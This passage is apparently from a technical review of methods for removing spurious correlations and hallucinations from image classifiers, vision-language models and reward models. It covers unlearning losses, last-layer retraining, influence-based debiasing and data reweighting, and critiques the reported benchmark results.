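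Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple classifier, that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. They also had a language model forget some of 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of them, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated quickly, and its models tended to produce gibberish. When the model had to forget 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only method that came close to a retrained model on the forgotten authors and stayed useful elsewhere. Gradient ascent can also forget unevenly. When Kwon and colleagues used it to remove a class from a network trained on Waterbirds, a gap of 43 percentage points remained between groups of test images.

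PURGE's runs used a β of 0.1, which makes NPO behave much more like gradient ascent. When the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, w is still about 0.89, and it reaches 0.18 only when the probability has fallen to a ten-billionth. The slowing that distinguishes NPO in theory was therefore weak over most of that fall.

With only two possible answers, making "yes" less likely is the same as making "no" more likely. Forgetting a false "yes" therefore pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training on the correct answer, and the methods differ only in how hard they push. If p is the probability of "yes" and z is the score by which "yes" leads "no", gradient ascent pushes z down with strength 1 − p and ordinary training on "no" with strength p. For a false "yes" that starts at a probability of 0.9:

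| Method | Push on z at p = 0.9 | Push on z at p = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary training on "no" | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Gradient ascent gives the most weight to examples the model already gets right, while ordinary training gives the most weight to those it gets wrong, which seems more sensible. Any claim that the forgetting losses help therefore needs a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images.

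The retain term matters in every version. When Xing and colleagues left out the part of their loss that preserved whole sentences, the share of captions with an invented object fell further, from 38.9% to 36.1%, but people could hardly read the text. The retain set should also include examples closely related to what the model is meant to forget. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), several methods that made an image network forget aquarium fish also made it noticeably worse at recognising other fish. A retain term can also help forgetting. Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting improved as they raised the term's weight from 0 to 2, then worsened as they raised it towards 5.

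### What PURGE achieved

PURGE's developers tested three open vision-language models. PURGE-M with NPO gave the best results on most benchmarks:

| Measure (original model → PURGE-M with NPO) | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object, CHAIR | 41.2% → 11.3% | 32.4% → 9.6% | 36.2% → 20.7% |
| Captions with a hallucination, AMBER | 48.6% → 11.3% | 26.5% → 8.3% | 47.3% → 21.6% |
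| Share of the picture's objects that captions mention, AMBER | 61.0% → 74.1% | 62.3% → 85.2% | 55.8% → 68.2% |
| Questions with misleading cues, MM-SpuBench | 59.7% → 71.9% | 73.8% → 88.7% | 60.1% → 64.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy on PURGE's own test | 32.0% → 60.1% | 46.3% → 62.8% | 47.5% → 59.2% |

The caption results are the most persuasive. Training used only yes/no questions, so the improvement carried over to a different task, and the captions did not become safer by leaving things out, since they mentioned more of what the pictures showed. But the worst-group figures show how much remained. After training, all three models were still wrong on about four in ten examples in their worst group. (For LLaVA on MM-SpuBench, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* gives 71.9% in one place and 78.3% in another.)

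The scores on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in COCO photographs, are harder to interpret. On POPE's easiest questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 98.1% and Qwen3-VL's from 79.1% to 99.6%. But Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, measured 91.9% for a LLaVA model of the same generation without any unlearning, so PURGE's starting figure for LLaVA looks too low. They also rechecked the labels and found that, of the questions whose official answer is "yes", 9.3% name an object that is not visible and another 13.8% are ambiguous. Even if every ambiguous case counts in its favour, a model that answered strictly from the picture would score about 95%. The trained models score 98% and above, so they must reproduce some of the labelling mistakes, perhaps because they also learned COCO's labelling habits.

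POPE's hardest questions should be the best test of a background association, because the absent objects they name often appear with the objects in the picture. Half the questions have the answer "yes", so the false alarm rate can be calculated from accuracy and recall. The original LLaVA's accuracy of 77.6% and recall of 55.2% imply that it had no false alarms and that all its errors were missed objects. After PURGE-M with NPO, it found 91.7% of the objects that were present but wrongly reported about 6% of the absent ones, so the whole gain came from recognising more of the objects that were present.

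A more direct test used images that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The original model reported the object in 56% to 65% of these images, and the trained models did so in 12% to 23%. PURGE-D, the version that needs the fewest resources, did best on all three sets of images. PURGE-M did worst, even on the set built with its own procedure, but it did better than PURGE-D on captions and on questions with several possible answers.

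PURGE-D also produced the clearest loss of ability. LLaVA's F1 score fell from 69.6 to 57.2 on AMBER's questions about relations between objects, and from 95.1 to 93.5 on questions about whether an object is present. Images that show an object without its surroundings, or the surroundings without the object, give a model little chance to learn relations. But Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 improved on the same questions, and PURGE-M raised all of LLaVA's AMBER scores. On three benchmarks, PURGE-M changed fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers from right to wrong.

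The ranking of the three versions is uncertain because the main results come from single runs. When the developers repeated the training three times with half as much data, PURGE-D scored highest on POPE for both models they tried. PURGE-M scored highest on MM-SpuBench, though for Qwen3-VL it led PURGE-H by only half a point.

NPO usually beat the other two losses. With PURGE-M, LLaVA invented an object in 20.4% of captions after gradient ascent, 17.5% after KL-regularised forgetting and 11.3% after NPO. Exceptions included PURGE-D on Qwen3-VL, where KL-regularised forgetting scored 97.2% on POPE's easiest questions and NPO scored 91.1%. KL-regularised forgetting also raised LLaVA's accuracy on photographs with the object but without the cue from 52% to 70%, which is difficult to explain from the losses alone because nothing in the KL loss rewards a model for recognising objects that it used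 to miss.

Waterbirds provides the closest thing to a comparison with ordinary training. The developers used CLIP, a model that matches images to text:

| Training of CLIP | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on PURGE's version of the data | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| PURGE-D with NPO | 83.5% | 75.1% |
| PURGE-H with NPO | 86.3% | 79.3% |
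| PURGE-M with NPO | 90.9% | 79.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 32 points on the worst group and PURGE-M gained 35, so most of PURGE-M's gain seems to come from the choice of images. The forgetting loss may have helped more with average accuracy, which ordinary fine-tuning lowered by almost ten points and PURGE-M preserved. The vision-language experiments did not include this comparison, so it is unknown how much of their gains depends on forgetting.

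The results also depend on which parameters the training changes. PURGE uses LoRA, which trains a small set of parameters added to the language model. For LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, it also trains the projector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use. With LoRA alone, 29.1% of LLaVA's captions still mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 11.3% when the projector was trained too. Qwen3.5 has no separate projector, which may be why it improved less.

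Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, got their best results by training only the output layer. They covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO photographs, and an older LLaVA model correctly denied the object's presence only 49% of the time. Yet simple classifiers trained on the internal states of such models could tell whether the object was there more than 95% of the time, so the information was in the models but not reflected in their answers. Li and colleagues then trained the output layer, using gradient ascent on invented phrases and ordinary training on correct captions, and the older model correctly denied the object's presence 84% of the time. On a newer LLaVA model, training the output layer raised the F1 score from 81.9 to 83.4, whereas LoRA lowered it to 77.6 and training all the parameters lowered it to 80.4.

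The two studies used different forget sets, so their results do not contradict each other. Neither study shows where the association is stored, and a new output layer could compensate for an association that remains active in earlier layers. In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that light retraining after standard unlearning brought hallucinations back, so a low hallucination rate alone is not evidence of removal.

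### When nobody has labelled the spurious feature

PURGE-D and PURGE-H require the object's location, and PURGE-M requires a language model that can predict the cue. An older method, UnLearning from Experience (Mitchell et al., 2024), requires neither. It trains two networks on the same batches of images. The first is trained normally and is likely to learn the shortcut. The second learns the same task but is penalized for relying on the parts of the image that the first relies on.

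To find those parts, the method computes a saliency map g, the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input. It shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the answer. The second network minimises

λ · L_class + (1 − λ) · ‖N(−g₁) − N(g₂)‖²

L_class is the usual classification loss, g₁ and g₂ are the two networks' maps, and N divides a map by its largest absolute value. Because of the minus sign, the penalty is smallest when the second map is the reverse of the first. As written, it rewards the second network for responding to the shortcut in the opposite direction rather than ignoring it. The classification loss has to limit this, since a reversed shortcut gives wrong answers on aligned examples.

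Mitchell and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits with a mark in the corner that revealed the label. On digits without the mark, an ordinary network was right 85% of the time and the second network 95%. When the colour of the digit itself revealed the label, the accuracies were 21% and 40%. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a penalty based on location cannot easily separate them. When there was nothing to unlearn, accuracy on ordinary digits was 97% with the method and 99% without it.

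On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 89.6% instead of 97.3%. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 41.1% to 85.3% on CelebA, and from 28.4% to 71.6% on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object are spurious. These experiments trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, and the penalty compared the features entering that layer instead of pixels. When Mitchell and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch on Waterbirds with pixel maps, worst-group accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 23.5% for ordinary training. Much of the success therefore depends on pretrained features that already separate birds from backgrounds.

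The method relies on shortcuts being easier to learn than the task, and it still needs some labels. Mitchell and colleagues chose λ, the learning rate and the regularisation strength by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing the background of each image in that set.

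## Correcting a trained classifier with small parameter changes

Mitchell and colleagues got their best Waterbirds result by training only the last layer of a pretrained network. Several other methods also leave most of a trained classifier unchanged, and one changes a single weight per class. Such small changes can work only if the network already represents the core feature but gives it too little weight.

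An image classifier such as a ResNet has two parts. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features z, and each feature comes from one channel, or neuron. The last layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum:

scores = Wz + b

If some features respond to webbed feet and others to water, the weights in W determine how much each counts towards "waterbird".

### Retraining the last layer

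Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. DFR keeps the earlier layers of an ordinarily trained network and fits a new last layer by logistic regression. It uses a small held-out set with equally many images from each group, so that giving weight to the background does not lower the loss.

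One experiment replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey to check whether ordinary networks had learned to recognise birds. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, scored 38.4% and 94% respectively. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did little better on the grey images, at 95.5%. The class scores were also close to the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the background alone. When a class score is such a sum, a new last layer can reduce the background's contribution without disturbing the bird's.

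These networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, which may partly explain why they could recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore revisited Shah and colleagues' test, which joins digits to harder images, and treated the digit as the spurious feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, logistic regression on the networks' internal features could still recover the core feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, the regression recovered the core feature even from the photographs, almost as well as a network trained on them alone. So a few conflicting examples in the original training data seem to strongly affect whether DFR can work.

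In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the Waterbirds result and then tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in that collection have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group.

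| Group | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted on | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues count this as a gain of 21 points, because they measure the change in the group that was worst before the correction. After the correction, benign lesions without a patch are the worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points.

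The patch also doesn't seem to explain the original errors on malignant lesions, since pasting one on made almost no difference. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, so the network was probably biased towards predicting "benign", and the balanced data corrected that. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, similarly found that balancing the classes alone sometimes accounts for a significant gain. After DFR, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes. Perhaps pasted patches look different from real ones and the new last layer learned to associate them with malignancy, in which case the correction introduced a new spurious association.

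Le and colleagues also found that DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A new last layer can't separate two features that a single neuron combines. Because DFR leaves the earlier layers unchanged, restoration tests like Lu and Ji's are especially relevant to it.

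### Fast Model Debiasing

In *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) adapted a data-deletion technique to correct biased models. Their method, Fast Model Debiasing (FMD), measures how much a spurious feature affects a model's predictions, estimates how much each training example contributed to that effect, and corrects the model in one step.

The measurement uses counterfactual examples. If aᵢ is the spurious feature of example i, āᵢ its altered value and xᵢ everything else, the bias over m examples is

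B = (1/m) Σ |P(y | xᵢ, aᵢ) − P(y | xᵢ, āᵢ)|

Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for a duck on a lake and 0.3 for the same duck in a field. That pair contributes 0.6 to the average, B. A classifier that gives every image the same probability has a B of zero, so a low B is a good sign only if accuracy is also high.

To trace the bias to its sources, FMD uses an influence function, which estimates what would happen if one training example z counted slightly more. (Susceptibilities, covered in the next section, are a related measure.) Training has found parameters θ̂ at which the average loss is at its minimum. Giving z an extra weight ε moves that minimum a little, and to a first approximation the parameters follow it by

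Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of B gives the example's influence on the bias:

I(z) = −∇B(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that giving training example z more weight would increase the bias. Chen and colleagues tried this on a simple classifier that told coloured 3s from 8s, with 95% of the training examples aligned. The examples that increased the bias most were aligned, and those that reduced it most were among the 5% that conflicted.

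The same formula run backwards approximates deletion. FMD could therefore unlearn the most harmful training examples, but the usual version works with counterfactual pairs from a small separate dataset, so it does not need the training data. If cᵢ is an aligned example and c̄ᵢ its counterfactual, the update is

θ_new = θ̂ + Σ H⁻¹ [∇L(cᵢ, θ̂) − ∇L(c̄ᵢ, θ̂)]

This approximates what training would have produced if each cᵢ had been replaced by c̄ᵢ. It resembles a step of Newton's method, which also uses H⁻¹ to take longer steps where the loss curves gently. (Since H is defined as an average over n training examples, an exact replacement would divide the sum by n. The published formula omits this factor.)

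Aligned examples produce only small gradients in a biased network, so most of the update comes from the counterfactuals that the network misclassifies. This makes the update close to one step of ordinary training on conflicting examples. Chen and colleagues also update only the last layer in their main experiments, so FMD is more similar to DFR than the word "unlearning" suggests.

The derivation assumes that θ̂ minimises a smooth, strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and that the change is small enough for a linear approximation. Deep networks don't satisfy the first assumption, but a last layer on top of fixed features does, given some regularisation, because fitting it is logistic regression. In a test on coloured digits, updating one layer raised accuracy from 51.3% to 71.2% and updating two raised it to 74.2%, but updating three raised it to only 61.5%.

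On CelebA's blond-hair task, FMD raised worst-group accuracy from 47.4% to 87.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 93.4%. It took 191 seconds, while retraining the whole network with a method that concentrates on the worst group took eight hours and reached 84.4% worst-group accuracy. There are no true counterfactuals for portraits, so Chen and colleagues paired people of opposite gender who had the same hair colour and shared as many other labelled attributes as possible.

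The results were weaker elsewhere. On census data, FMD cut the effect of gender on income predictions from 0.0195 to 0.0005, but accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.9% because gender also predicts income in the test data. In GPT-2, an early language model, FMD reduced the preference for stereotyped sentences about gender and religion but increased it for race, from 58.9% to 60.4% (50% is neutral).

### Penalising sensitivity to the spurious feature

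Another approach is to find the direction in a network's internal features that represents the spurious feature and train the network to ignore movement along it. In 2024 Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, did this with labels that record only whether each image contains the spurious feature. If a(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer and t is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the rest, the direction is

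h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

where bars denote averages. This vector points from the average image without the feature to the average image with it. Earlier work usually trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of image and used its weights as the direction, but the weights that separate best also compensate for noise. Dreyer and colleagues checked both by adding the feature to images and measuring how the activations moved. In one network, h had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average movement, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifiers' directions.

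Fine-tuning then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L_penalty = (∇ₐf(a(x)) · h)²

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the output f changes as the activations move along h. Training changes only the layers after the chosen one, because changing earlier layers could alter the direction. The penalty can also apply to a single class. In one experiment, photographs of tench, a fish, carried a timestamp, and the network could learn to ignore timestamps for "tench" while still using them for "digital clock".

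Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on images that all contained the spurious feature. For one network, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 77.7% on hand X-rays with altered brightness, from 43.5% to 62.6% on ImageNet photographs with timestamps, and from 34.9% to 57.0% on skin lesions with a message hidden in the pixel values. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most two points. But accuracy on clean skin images was still 74.3%, 17 points higher than on the altered ones, so much of the association remained. The penalty also covers only small changes along one direction, so a network could satisfy it and still respond to a large change, or to some part of the spurious feature that lies in another direction.

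### Erasing channels and editing single weights

*Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) introduces EvA, a method meant to make last-layer retraining less dependent on balanced data. EvA picks out the channels that seem spurious for each class, sets their last-layer weights for that class to zero, and retrains the remaining weights.

One version, EvA-C, compares each channel's activations on the biased training data with its activations on unbiased data, and erases the channels that differ most. The other, EvA-E, uses only the biased data and erases the channels that contribute most to the network's confidence. EvA-E relies on the usual assumption that spurious features are easier to learn.

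With a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% after ordinary training, 81.3% with EvA-E, 83.3% with DFR and 86.7% with EvA-C. On a larger network, when the share of conflicting images in the held-out data fell from 50% to 20%, worst-group accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 83.2% with DFR and from 92.1% to 87.8% with EvA-C.

He and colleagues also trained a network on images in which every 0 was red and every 1 was green, and used a validation set of mixed colours to guide the erasure. When the validation labels followed the digit, the corrected network was 97.3% accurate on digits and close to chance on colour. When they followed the colour, it was 98.7% accurate on colour and close to chance on digits. The validation labels determined which feature counted as spurious, as Lin and colleagues' proof would suggest.

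Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change just one last-layer weight per class. They copy the network and train the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious feature itself, such as water. They then score each connection in the copy by its activations and gradients, favouring those most specific to the feature. In the original network, they replace the corresponding weight wⱼ with

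(1 − r) · wⱼ − r · (‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

Here w is the list of all the weights for that class, and r, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit. At r = 1 the class's new decision boundary is perpendicular to the old one.

The new weight is not zero, although Hakemi and colleagues describe the edit as nullifying the weight's effect. With invented values of 1 for ‖w‖² and 0.1 for wⱼ, the full edit changes the weight to −19.9. Even at r = 0.13, the strength they found best for Waterbirds, it becomes −2.5. By the distinction drawn earlier, this is suppression rather than removal, because the feature now counts heavily against the class it used to favour, which offsets the support it still gets through other connections.

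The edit works well as measured by worst-group accuracy, which rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. It works less well when features overlap. In a test on a network that classified digits as odd or even, the edit could make the network fail on a single chosen digit without much harm to the others. This worked for most digits but not for 3, perhaps because 3 shares so many features with 8.

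The methods differ in the labels they need as well as in what they change:

| Method | What it changes | Labels needed for the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | The whole last layer | Group labels on a small held-out set |
| FMD | Usually the last layer, in one step | The feature's value in each counterfactual pair |
| Gradient penalty | All layers after the chosen one | Whether each image contains the feature |
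| EvA-C | The last layer, with some weights fixed at zero | Group labels to build an unbiased held-out set |
| EvA-E | The last layer, with some weights fixed at zero | None for training; group labels help with tuning |
| Single-weight edit | One last-layer weight per class | Images labelled for the feature, to train the copy |

Hakemi and colleagues list their method as needing no group labels, but they choose r using worst-group accuracy, which requires those labels. EvA-E depends less on group labels. With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.6% when tuned with them and 85.8% without. Ghaznavi et al. (2025), in *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, retrain the last layer without using group labels, even for tuning. They use the original network's losses to build a more balanced dataset, which works only if examples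 that conflict with the spurious association tend to have higher losses.

### A comparison on three kinds of bias

Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, compared FMD with more general unlearning methods. They used a ResNet-18 and three datasets:

- In CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, some species usually appear far from the camera. The forget set contained the distant birds.
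- In CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they put a red patch on half of the bird pictures and used those as the forget set.
- In CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, which is more common among the women in the training data than among the men.

The other methods were gradient ascent, LoRA and SCRUB, which trains the network to imitate a teacher on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set. Aylapuram and colleagues also retrained a network without the forget set for comparison. They measured unfairness using demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, and equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates. Each cell below gives test accuracy, then the percentage reduction in the parity gap, then in the odds gap. Negative numbers mean a gap widened.

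| Method | CUB-200 (distance) | CIFAR-10 (red patch) | CelebA (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 78.7 / 0 / 0 | 85.5 / 0 / 0 | 94.2 / 0 / 0 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 63.0 / 94.5 / 51.7 | 75.7 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 92.3 / −29.6 / 1.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.4 / 93.8 / 41.8 | 78.3 / −9.5 / −9.5 | 50.9 / 97.4 / 98.1 |
| LoRA | 57.5 / 88.5 / −11.1 | 79.0 / 30.3 / 30.3 | 88.3 / −11.8 / 18.8 |
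| SCRUB | 45.7 / 91.9 / 8.5 | 84.7 / 22.1 / 22.1 | 91.0 / 57.6 / −71.1 |
| FMD | 65.1 / 94.9 / 46.6 | 80.4 / −34.7 / −34.7 | not tested |

The table shows that some of the fairness gains came with large losses of accuracy, although the paper's summary describes the loss as minimal. Gradient ascent on CelebA produced the largest gain, but accuracy fell from 94.2% to 50.9%. That is about what guessing would achieve on a yes/no question, and a network that guesses treats men and women equally. FMD had the best fairness scores of the unlearning methods on CUB-200, but it lowered accuracy by almost 14 points.

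Aylapuram and colleagues acknowledge that gradient ascent forgot too much on CelebA, but it still ranks first there on their combined score. The score rewards low accuracy on the forget set and gives it four times the weight of either fairness or general accuracy. Rewarding low accuracy would make sense if the aim were to delete a class, but a network that had unlearned only the association would still label a bird with a red patch correctly. The retrained network used as the standard labeled only 14.1% of patched birds correctly.

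Aylapuram and colleagues suggest that FMD failed on the red patch because the counterfactual images had the patch masked, and its absence then became a sign of the class. However, they fine-tuned the network on these images with a different loss instead of taking Chen and colleagues' Newton-style step, so the failure is weak evidence against FMD itself. They left FMD out of the CelebA comparison because counterfactual portraits are hard to make, although Chen and colleagues had managed with matched pairs. On CelebA, even retraining from scratch without the forget set widened the parity gap by 29.6%, so deleting the chosen examples did not remove the association.

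## Reweighting the training data and training again

A developer can change the training data and train a new network instead of correcting the existing one. This can work better because an association can persist in a trained network after the examples that taught it are removed. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), networks that had learned a spurious pattern from a few examples were trained for 70 more passes through the data without those examples, and they still relied on the pattern about as much as before. A correction based on influence functions did no better.

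Retraining helps only if the new data no longer favours the association. Deleting or balancing whole groups of examples is a crude way to achieve this. More selective approaches give each example its own weight or remove a small number of especially harmful examples.

### Patterning and susceptibilities

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ask what training data would make a network generalise in a desired way. Their method, patterning, measures how each training example affects a chosen behaviour, then solves for the changes to the data that would produce the desired behaviour.

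The measurement is called a susceptibility. In physics, the term can describe how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models, where a susceptibility is the rate at which a behaviour changes as one training example starts to count more.

Retraining the network once per example would take far too long, so the method samples many slightly altered copies of the trained network that still fit the data well. For a copy with parameters w, let L(w) be its average training loss, ℓ_z(w) its loss on training example z, and φ(w) a number that measures the behaviour, such as the loss on a set of test questions. φ is known as an observable. The susceptibility is

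χ_z(φ) = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L]

where Cov is the covariance across the copies. If copies that do unusually well on z tend to have a high test loss, the covariance is negative and χ is positive, so giving z more weight would raise the test loss.

Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* why a covariance measures a rate of change. A copy's probability of being sampled is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) times a factor that keeps copies near the trained network, where n is the number of training examples and β sets how closely copies must fit the data. Moving a small share h of the data's total weight onto z multiplies each copy's probability by exp(−nβh(ℓ_z − L)), apart from a constant. Copies that do well on z become more likely, and the average of φ shifts only if φ varies with the loss on z. Differentiating that average with respect to h gives −nβ · Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L],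 and the definition drops the constant nβ.

An influence function estimates a similar response using the inverse of the Hessian. In deep networks that inverse usually doesn't exist, because the loss is flat in some directions, but the covariance still exists.

### From susceptibilities to weights

An invented example with two behaviours and three preference pairs shows how patterning uses these measurements. The behaviours are a reward model's losses on two sets of test comparisons, Easy and Hard. The better response is the longer one in the Easy set and the shorter one in the Hard set.

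| Training pair | Susceptibility of Easy loss | Susceptibility of Hard loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: prefers a longer response that is hardly better | −1 | +2 |
| B: prefers a shorter response that is more accurate | +2 | −1 |
| C: prefers a correct response to a wrong one of equal length | −1 | −1 |

Giving A more weight would lower the Easy loss and raise the Hard loss, because A rewards length. Each column sums to zero, since giving every pair the same extra weight changes nothing.

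Let χ be the matrix with one row per behaviour and one column per pair, s the list of changes in weight, and dμ the desired changes in the two losses. The task is to solve χs = dμ. With three unknowns and two equations there are many solutions, and patterning takes the one with the smallest sum of squares:

s = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

Pair j then gets the weight ρⱼ = 1 + αsⱼ, where α sets the strength of the intervention.

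The choice of target determines whether the model has to get worse on the Easy set. The target dμ = (1, −1) means raising the Easy loss by 1 and lowering the Hard loss by 1. The formula then gives s = (−1/3, 1/3, 0), which shifts weight from A to B. At α = 1.5, the weights of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.5 and 1. The target (0, −1) means lowering the Hard loss by 1 without changing the Easy loss. In that case s = (−1/3, 0, 1/3), which shifts weight from A to C.

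Elliott and Murfet point out that reweighting cannot achieve some targets. Other targets require large changes to the data weights because the behaviours respond to the data in nearly the same way, which also makes the calculation amplify measurement errors.

### Choosing between two rules

Wang and Murfet tested patterning on small networks that classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. They left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, such as "))((". A network could then fit the training data perfectly either by checking that the parentheses nest properly or by just counting whether there are equal numbers of each. Counting is like a spurious rule that no training example contradicts.

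Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks, ranging from those that counted to those that checked nesting. They used the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity, as the observable because theory predicts that training favours the less complex of two solutions that fit equally well. The training strings that best separated the rules were near misses. "Almost nested" strings would be valid without two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind. They generated more of each and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

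| Strings added | Average accuracy on the strings left out of training |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Almost nested | 0.4% |
| Almost equal | 49.7% |

Adding almost-nested strings made all 100 networks count. Adding almost-equal strings made more networks check nesting. The predicted reason was that these strings would make counting more complex, but they mainly made nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a theory of very small changes.

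Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so training data can favour one rule without including any example on which their answers differ. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' proof that the spurious feature cannot be identified from the data alone, because Wang and Murfet had already tested the networks on the omitted strings and knew which rule each one followed.

### Debiasing a reward model

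Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to length and formatting bias in a much larger model. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, on about 74,500 preference pairs from a public collection called Skywork. Training minimised

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and σ converts the difference to a probability.

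They used the RM-Bench benchmark both to define the bias and to measure it. Each of its correct and incorrect responses comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. The correct response is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard ones.

The observables were the losses on these three sets, and the target was (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses. A second version used fifteen observables, one for each combination of five subject areas and three difficulties. Its target raised the Easy loss and lowered the Hard loss by equal amounts within each area. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs:

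| Test | Original data | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2). The best comparable method suppresses formatting features while the model runs, and its largest reported gain was 13.2 points, on a different reward model.

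### Whether the fall on Easy comparisons is a cost

The 14-point fall on Easy comparisons is consistent with the target, but that doesn't make it harmless. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on all three sets, because they contain the same responses in different styles. Normal accuracy, about 70%, is therefore the natural reference point. By that standard, about 17 points of the original model's Easy accuracy came from style, and losing them is the intended effect. After patterning, Easy accuracy was within five points of Normal, but Hard accuracy was still 12.5 points below it. The falls of about 1.5 points on Normal comparisons and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, are better estimates of the harm.

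The results by subject area show that this average conceals large differences:

| Subject area | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

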